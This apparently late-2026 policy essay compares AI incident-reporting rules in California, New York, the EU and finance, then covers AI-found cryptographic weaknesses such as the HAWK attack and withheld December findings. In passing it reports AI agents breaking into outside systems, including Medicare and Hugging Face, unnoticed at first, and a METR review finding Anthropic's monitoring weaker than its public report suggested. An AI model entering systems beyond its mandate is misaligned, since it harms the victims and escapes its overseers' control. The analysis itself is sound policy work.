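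The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but not, on that list, with banks, software makers or foreign governments. The state must start publishing anonymised annual reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips. These may show how common incidents are, but a bank couldn't use them to check whether it had been a victim.

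New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require the same frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk.

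New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks and licenses crypto companies, so if the office shared the report, the department's examiners could learn quickly about an AI incident that threatened those firms. But because New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, the office will probably never receive reports of many incidents that matter to banks.

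### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in the Act means the risk of large-scale harm from a very capable model, not the spread of trouble between financial firms. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

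A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks, including the risk that a model could help carry out cyberattacks. A signatory normally has to give the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose by the time it puts the model on the EU market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

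The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to property. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a French health portal, OpenAI might have had five days from discovering its model's involvement, provided the breach counted as serious.

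| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Published | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Government only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
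| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a developer may leave out of published documents | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. There is less agreement about incident reporting. A laboratory that operates in all three places might have to report the same event on three different schedules, though Davis Polk notes that the New York office may accept federal rules as an alternative to its own.

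### Banks and software makers

Financial firms have less time to report an incident, and the threshold is far lower than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | First deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | The firm's supervisor |
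| US bank regulators' notification rule | Banks | Deciding that a serious computer incident has occurred | 36 hours | The bank's main federal regulator |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | Listed companies | Deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days | The public |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Learning that attackers are using a flaw in the product | 24 hours | The EU's cyber agency and a national response team |

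DORA requires financial firms to report incidents in stages. After the first notice, a firm sends a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one about a month later. Supervisors therefore learn of an outage while the firm is still investigating it. The Code of Practice also uses staged reports, which weakens OpenAI's argument that it had to establish the facts about the Medicare break-in before telling anyone.

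The SEC's rule is the only one of the four that requires publication. A company can take a reasonable amount of time to decide whether an incident is material. It doesn't have to give technical details that would hinder its repairs, and the US attorney general can authorise a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Once they are listed, the rule would cover a material break-in at Anthropic, but not a flaw that its model found in someone else's software.

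The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already on sale. After the 24-hour warning, the maker must send more information within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves. This gives banks a better chance of hearing about an attack on shared software. But the law largely exempts volunteers who give their code away, so it offers less protection for the open-source components that many banks use.

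### A flaw in 300 banks' software and no attack

Suppose a lab finds during testing that its new model can exploit a flaw in a payments program used by 300 banks. The program's maker doesn't know about the flaw, and there is no sign that an attacker has used it.

California's 15-day deadline would not apply, because a successful test on the laboratory's own copy of the program is not a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline probably would not apply either, even after January. If the laboratory concluded that the model posed a catastrophic risk, it would have to include that conclusion in its next confidential summary to California, or in its transparency report when it released the model. Either document might be months away, and the laboratory would not have to name the program in it.

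An employee could report the flaw sooner. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but they would need good reason to think the flaw was that serious.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring disclosure. A signatory of the Code would have to describe the model's hacking ability to the AI Office when it put the model on the EU market. If the model was already on the market and the finding seriously undermined the case for its safety, the signatory would have to update its report. The AI Office would learn that the model could attack software of this kind, but not necessarily which program had the flaw.

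The banks would have nothing to report, since no incident has happened. If the laboratory warned one of them, that bank could voluntarily notify its supervisor of a significant threat under DORA. The program's maker would not face the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline either, because that deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw. Reporting to Gold Eagle is also voluntary.

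The Cyber Resilience Act will close a small part of this gap in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to report a flaw they find in a component of their product to whoever makes or maintains that component. An AI laboratory that found such a flaw would have to report it if it sold a product in the EU containing the component. Otherwise, the maker or maintainer would hear about the flaw only if the laboratory followed its own disclosure policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do.

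If a thief found the flaw two months later and used it to disable payments at one EU bank, the bank would have at most a day to tell its supervisor. The program's maker would have a day from learning of the attack to report it. The laboratory, which had known about the flaw for two months, would still have no reporting deadline unless its own model had been involved in the attack.

These laws require the least disclosure before an attack, when a warning is most useful. This makes some sense, because an attack gives a regulator a clear event and a date from which to set a reporting deadline, while a finding may turn out to be a false alarm.

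### What redaction can hide

A laboratory that has to publish a document can usually remove sensitive passages. SB 53 requires the laboratory to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. The public still can't judge whether the removed passages would have changed its view.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led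 METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A laboratory can't disclose a break-in that its monitoring has missed, as happened at first with the Medicare break-in. A government or bank that read only the public version of Anthropic's report would have been too confident that Anthropic would notice a similar incident quickly.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitoring system misses could help somebody evade it. But it could have published the conclusion the examples supported without those details. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the METR review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. A company under more commercial pressure might use that right.

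Anthropic did redact a later review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out.

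One difference between Anthropic's public and private versions shows how a published statement can be accurate but omit something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower number.

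The terms of METR's later review would be a useful model for the law. They allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. SB 53 leaves the company to explain its own redactions, and the company must describe the role of outside evaluators but does not have to hire any. The White House has since moved towards requiring them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

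### The bills before Congress

No federal law requires laboratories to report dangerous findings, but members of Congress have put forward three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. As introduced in July, it would require developers of the most capable models to disclose details of those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent reviewers check their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). The bill's disclosure rules would mostly extend duties like California's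 to the whole country and add outside checks on how companies carry them out.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which independent organisations would test. In the example of the payments program, the laboratory would have to satisfy these organisations about the model's hacking ability before the public could use it. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

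The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change the most. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The government could then learn of a dangerous capability at about the same time as the company. The draft would also make companies liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company whose agent broke into a bank would have a reason to improve its monitoring. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. If past trends continue, open-weight models will match today's best closed models well before then.

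All three bills are mainly about warning the government, so a bank or software maker would still depend on an official to pass the warning on.

The proposals also leave stronger state laws in place. Until Representative Lori Trahan revised it in November, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The earlier draft worried even people who wanted a federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

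None of the three bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Their prospects may improve in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice. President Trump can still veto a bill, and in September he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

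### Whether reporting should be mandatory

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to the break-ins of 2026, which the companies disclosed weeks or months late. Under a voluntary system, a company that reports promptly is embarrassed while a less careful rival stays quiet. A legal duty would require both to report. Reports from several companies would also let a regulator spot a problem that each company had dismissed as a one-off.

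The Frontier Model Forum's main objection is that companies will tell one another less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. This objection is weaker when the report is confidential and doesn't lead to punishment by itself. A duty to report could do more damage by giving labs a reason to stop testing, since a company that never tests its model against banking software has no findings to disclose. Lawmakers would therefore have to require the testing as well as the report, as the EU's Code does.

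Agencies could also do little with a legal notice about each of the tens of thousands of possible flaws that Anthropic alone finds in a year, and a store of these notices would attract hackers, as Gold Eagle's might. A narrower duty would make more sense. For example, the law could give a laboratory a few days to tell the maker about any confirmed critical flaw in software that many banks use, and require it to tell a supervisor only if the maker didn't respond. This would cover companies that have no disclosure policy while requiring little of those that already follow a good one.

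The case for a legal deadline is strongest when a laboratory's own agent has broken into someone else's systems. The event is clear, the victim is known, and a private warning gives attackers no information. But careless definitions could easily exclude such cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company might not have had to report the break-in that prompted the bill.

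## Attacks on cryptography: HAWK published, the December 2026 findings withheld

Lawmakers wrote these rules with software flaws and accidents in mind. During 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography, the methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. Anthropic published two sets of findings in full. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found more weaknesses, in methods that protect the internet today, but did not name them.

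### What digital signatures do for banks and for Bitcoin

A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret number, the private key, and that nobody has altered the message since. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. This works only if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one, so designers need a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely hard to reverse. In *Digital security*, Gongora gives the example of multiplying two very large prime numbers, which is much easier than finding the primes from their product.

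Banks use digital signatures to show that a website is theirs and that a payment instruction is genuine. They use related methods to agree on the keys that encrypt their traffic. A bank can sometimes stop or recall a forged payment. With Bitcoin, anyone who can produce the right signature can spend the coins, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply*, no central authority could reverse the transfer.

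When the mistake is in a program, its developers can correct it. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* mentions an October 2026 case in which an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network. The developers released patches before the details became public.

A weakness in the mathematics is harder to deal with, because a program can carry out a weak method perfectly and still be insecure. The owners have to replace the method itself, which means that both ends of every connection must support the new one and users need new keys. Many applications and devices also come with their own cryptography, so an organisation has to update each of them separately. The security company QuSecure raised this problem in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Some devices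 check that their software is genuine using a method built into the hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that these methods "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime".

Replacement also comes too late for data that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Suppose a bank must keep customer records private for ten years and needs three years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old method will need protection until 13 years from now, so some of them will be exposed if an attack becomes practical before then. Signatures carry less of this risk because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it. A bank is mostly safe if it switches to a new signature method before anyone can forge the old kind.

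### HAWK: a candidate that nobody used

HAWK was a proposed signature scheme in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. These machines use quantum mechanics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one, which nobody has yet built, could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In 2022, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for additional signature schemes that could withstand such a machine.

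In May 2026, NIST kept HAWK as one of nine candidates for a third round of review (NIST, 2026), despite some doubts. *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson and Apon, 2026) discusses NIST's comment that HAWK and one other candidate relied on "relatively novel security assumptions" that researchers needed to understand better.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack, but nobody knew whether this was possible. Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, which experts had missed in two years of reviewing HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

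One Anthropic researcher supervised the model. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mainly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

The attack cuts HAWK's effective key strength roughly in half. Strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. For the small HAWK-256 version, the expected work fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size could have restored the original strength, but it would have reduced the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

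The cryptographer Matthew Green was most concerned that the model weakened HAWK without inventing any fundamentally new mathematics. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), he explains that it applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Other methods that few people have studied closely may therefore have similar weaknesses.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July, with a paper and working code. *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026) reports that another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. They could decide that quickly because they had had weeks to study the attack.

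The confirmation was quick because anyone could run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see that it recovered the key. Most results in this field can't be checked that way. On the same day, Anthropic published an improved attack on a version of AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data, reduced from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it would still take far too long to run, so people had to check the argument on paper. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it.

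Publishing the HAWK attack carried almost no risk, because no system relied on HAWK and so no thief could use the attack. Publication also stopped NIST from standardising a scheme that was weaker than it looked. Anthropic ended its report, which came out about four months before the December 2026 findings, by asking how researchers should react if a model found an attack with an immediate effect on systems in use. It suggested that universities, governments and industry would have to work out the answer together.

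### The lattice papers of 30 November

The second set of findings was closer to systems that people use. On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), one presents a new quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make cryptography more efficient. Two NIST standards depend on structured lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

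The new algorithm is faster than earlier methods only on lattices far larger than those in use. In an example with invented formulas, an old attack takes 2^n steps for a lattice of size n, and a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²) steps.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^640 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^1,440 steps |

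The new attack is ineffective at a size of 256, slightly better at 1,024 and much better at 4,096. Mathematicians would call it a breakthrough, but it would give a bank using size 256 no reason to worry.

IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* explains that stronger versions of the two standards use more blocks but keep the block size at 256, so they never reach the sizes at which the new algorithm gives an advantage. Even 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that the research did not threaten the deployed standards.

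That assessment came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers that reviews such findings and advises on how to disclose them. Anthropic had shown its results to several members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The panel expects other researchers to improve the attack, but nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. It still advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods. The panel, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, reasoned that a delay would leave organisations relying on older systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break.

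Anthropic said the work had slightly lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, which are slower. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, responded by calling for alternatives, at least as a backup. Publication gave researchers a reason to start looking for alternatives years before anyone is likely to need them, without giving attackers a method they could run.

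The days before publication went less well, as rumours spread. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) traces them to a *Nature* story of 26 November about a potentially devastating breakthrough. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming but would not endanger deployed systems, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review panel's website, which gave no specific warning, and speculation grew quickly.

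Aaronson's description matched the papers well, but readers had to take it on trust. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, publicly reassured owners of Bitcoin and Ethereum before the release. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me". Knodel puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers. Both have a point, but Anthropic could have prevented much of the alarm, without helping attackers, by saying in one sentence that the results did not affect systems in use.

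### What came out between 2 and 5 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had made separate discoveries affecting cryptography already in use.

| Date in December 2026 | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | NSA | AI companies' discoveries affect some encryption systems; owners of national security systems should replace vulnerable methods at once |
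| 2 | National Cyber Director, NSA and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The advances are not an "immediate and widespread threat", but upgrades must speed up |
| 2 | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | Support for the government's advice |
| 2 | Bank of England | Lenders should move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible |
| 3 | NCSC | The new discovery makes it more important to meet existing deadlines |
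| By 4 | Newspapers | The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause or restrict this research |
| 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each had found weaknesses and reported them to the US government |

The eight companies' announcement, OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, is two sentences long and does not mention AI or any discovery. The Bank of England's call became public two days after it was made, through a Reuters story cited in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

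The clearest confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a *Financial Times* quotation in which he said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse also said there was no immediate danger. His confirmation was valuable because outsiders cannot check a secret result and he doesn't work for the companies.

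The reported NSA request came before the rumours of late November. According to the *Financial Times*, the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic either to pause their research on breaking cryptography or to limit it to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) noted on 4 December that nobody involved had officially confirmed this. *The New York Times* also reported a request to suspend the work. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about it.

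On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, had nothing to do with the lattice papers and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

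Two companies made such discoveries separately, but the statement does not specify whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, one laboratory rediscovered the other's findings within months using a similar model, and a third may soon do the same.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | December findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method in use? | No | Yes, but not at sizes the attack helps with | Yes |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers, in June | Several cryptographers, on 16 November | The US government |
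| What the public got | Paper and working code | Four papers | The existence of the weaknesses |
| What users had to do | Nothing | Keep migrating and prepare to switch again | Migrate sooner |

### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA described the danger differently in two documents on the same day. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the agency wrote in its own notice that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement, it and the other two agencies said that recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat.

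The notice and the joint statement can both be true, because a danger that is three years away can be significant today if replacing the cryptography takes four. The joint statement was also meant for everyone, while the notice was for people who run military and intelligence systems, whose secrets may have to last for decades and whose enemies are already recording encrypted traffic.

The joint statement is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out only a threat that is both "immediate and widespread". It is consistent with an attack that works now but is so expensive that only a government could use it against a few targets, or with one that could affect everybody in 2029. The laboratories went a little further on 5 December by denying any immediate threat to the public. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption*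 reports that the British government told people there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption.

A bank needs to know how much an attack would cost, how soon that cost might fall and which of its systems are exposed. None of the statements includes this information, even roughly. The agencies could have given a range for the cost or the timing without naming a method, and doing so probably would not have helped an attacker much.

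### The fall in Bitcoin's price

Bitcoin traded above $59,000 on the afternoon of 2 December. By the afternoon of 4 December it had fallen more than 18% to $48,260, below $50,000 for the first time in three years, and it fell further on 5 December. The drop on 4 December alone was 8.1%, which implies a price of about $52,500 beforehand, so more than half of the two-day fall came before that day's drop. The British confirmation and the reports about the NSA's request came out between the announcement and the losses on 4 December, but no new technical detail did.

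Investors were reacting to the possibility that Bitcoin's cryptography was affected. No agency had said it was, and nobody is known to have used the new findings to steal bitcoin. Analysts at Citigroup saw the fall as consistent with investors treating quantum computing as a challenge to the case for owning Bitcoin, although the new findings came from AI. Bitcoin had also been falling for much of the year, from about $97,000, so some of the week's selling may have had other causes.

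The vagueness of the 2 December news made it harder to interpret. Specialists had been able to read the mathematics in the lattice papers and tell Bitcoin owners within hours that the results did not threaten them, but after 2 December they could only guess. One investor quoted by The Block offered two quite different explanations of what had alarmed the NSA.

It is less clear that vagueness made the fall bigger. If investors think there is a 20% chance that a secret finding affects a coin, and that the coin would then lose 80% of its value, its price should fall by about 16% while the finding stays secret. If the finders named the affected methods, the price would either recover completely or end up 80% below its original level. Weighted by those odds, the average loss is still 16%. Secrecy adds to the average loss only if investors overestimate the danger or demand extra compensation for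 not knowing. Both seem likely in a week of frightening headlines, but neither explains the whole fall.

Secrecy also makes the market unfair, because anyone who knew which methods were affected could have traded on that knowledge before 2 December and could still do so afterwards. Sabah reports that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle had received briefings and were asking the government for more detail. There is no evidence that anybody at these companies traded on what they heard, but each briefing gives more people valuable information.

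### An upgrade that nobody can order

The Bank of England can tell a lender to replace its cryptography and later ask whether it did, but Bitcoin has no chief executive or supervisor to receive such an instruction. Its creator, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, has not been reliably heard from since 2011.

Changing Bitcoin's signature method takes two voluntary steps. Developers first have to agree on a new method and persuade the people who run the network's computers to install it. Then every owner has to move their coins to an address that uses it. A bank can replace its customers' keys for them, but bitcoin owners have to sign the transactions that move their coins themselves, unless an exchange holds the coins and does it for them.

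Some Bitcoin owners have died, lost their keys or stopped paying attention. If the network keeps accepting old signatures, a thief who can forge them could take these owners' coins. Developers have proposed a deadline after which the network would freeze any coins still secured by the old signature method. That would protect the market from a flood of stolen coins, but it would also take money from owners who had merely missed the announcement. No court or regulator can settle this for Bitcoin as a whole, so enough of its users have to agree on what to do.

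Some coins are more exposed than others because their public keys are already visible on the blockchain, and an attacker needs the public key to try to calculate the private one. Owners can check whether their keys are visible. Moving the exposed coins first would reduce the risk, even before anyone knows whether the December findings apply to them.

Ethereum researcher Justin Drake argued that the lattice papers vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely only on signatures built from hash functions. If either network had adopted lattice signatures in 2025, its users would now be wondering whether to move again. However, hash-based signatures are much larger than the ones Bitcoin uses today, so fewer transactions would fit into each block.

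### Whether to name the affected algorithms

Buterin wants the affected algorithms named, but the laboratories and agencies have kept the names secret. Almost nobody argues that the laboratories should publish their methods, because attackers could start using them at once, while migrating to other algorithms takes years.

How much a name would help an attacker depends on how many candidates there are. Green points out that public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of hard problems. Suppose an attacker had five plausible targets and searched them one at a time, in random order. The attacker would reach the right one on the third search, on average, so a name would shorten the search by about two-thirds. That would matter to a small criminal group, but less to a hostile state, which could search all five at once.

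Announcing that weaknesses exist may have helped attackers more than a name would. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Claude to improve on the known attacks on AES, it barely tried because it considered the task impossible, and they had to keep pushing it. An attacker who knows that somebody has succeeded is less likely to give up. The agencies accepted that risk on 2 December, presumably because they couldn't get thousands of organisations to hurry without giving a reason.

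Naming the affected algorithms would also be of limited help to defenders, because the remedy is the same whichever they are. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, whom AI companies had briefed, told a user to "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" was affected. These are the two main families of older public-key methods, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. His advice is therefore sound for a bank planning its defenses, though it doesn't identify the weakness.

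But few organisations can replace all their vulnerable cryptography at once. A bank with 400 vulnerable systems and enough staff to convert 100 a year has to choose which to convert first, and it could choose much better if it knew which methods were weakest. Cryptocurrency projects need to know this even more, because each project depends on particular methods and has to persuade its users that a disruptive change, such as freezing coins, is necessary. That is hard to do with a warning that doesn't name the weak methods.

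On 20 November, Chris Peikert, a member of the review panel, wrote that uncertainty about what AI can do to widely used cryptography "does real damage", partly because it could push people away from sound schemes. He asked laboratories to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing power to test them, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. A list of failed attacks would have been especially useful in December, because it would have shown which schemes had survived a serious attempt to break them.

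The laboratories' defence relies partly on Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. According to the joint statement's summary of Goldwasser's article in *Fortune* that week, slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument against the pause that the NSA reportedly wanted, but a weaker one for secrecy, because if adversaries will find the same weaknesses anyway, withholding the names gives only temporary protection.

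AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), took the same passage as a sign that the companies were continuing their tests. The companies may nevertheless have accepted part of the request. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which resembles the smaller teams the NSA had reportedly proposed. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

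Small teams make leaks less likely, but close coordination gives the NSA a chance to use the weaknesses for spying. In this case the government has told everyone to stop using vulnerable methods, which suggests that defence came first. Foreign banks still have to trust the government about how urgent the danger is. It is not public whether Gold Eagle, the government's clearing house for software flaws, had any part in handling the reports.

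ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites a comment by the news site Axios that governments and companies must now warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers. They could have done better on both counts with a few additions:

- a date by which they would name the affected methods, even a distant one
- a rough estimate of what an attack would cost
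- a review by independent cryptographers, who could confirm the severity without giving the details
- a hash commitment, so that outsiders could later check what the companies had known

The publication date seems the most important, because software makers hurry when they know when a flaw in their product will become public. The companies gave no date for the withheld findings. Their plan to finish migrating by mid-2027 would be a natural starting point for setting one, although many banks will need longer.

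### Replacing cryptography at banks

The organisations that know most about the findings have set themselves much earlier deadlines than the official ones.

| Who | Target for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier; previously several years away |
| Cloudflare | 2027, with most critical systems by the end of March; previously 2029 |
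| US national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Most important systems by the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures; the rest by 2035 |
| UK organisations | Most urgent upgrades by 2031; everything by 2035 |
| UK lenders | As soon as possible |

The companies' decision to bring their migrations forward by several years is probably the best public evidence of how seriously they take what they found. Doing so is expensive, and they are unlikely to have done it for show. However, technology companies run mostly modern software that they control. A bank may have 15-year-old payment hardware and suppliers unfamiliar with ML-KEM, so it can't simply copy their timetable.

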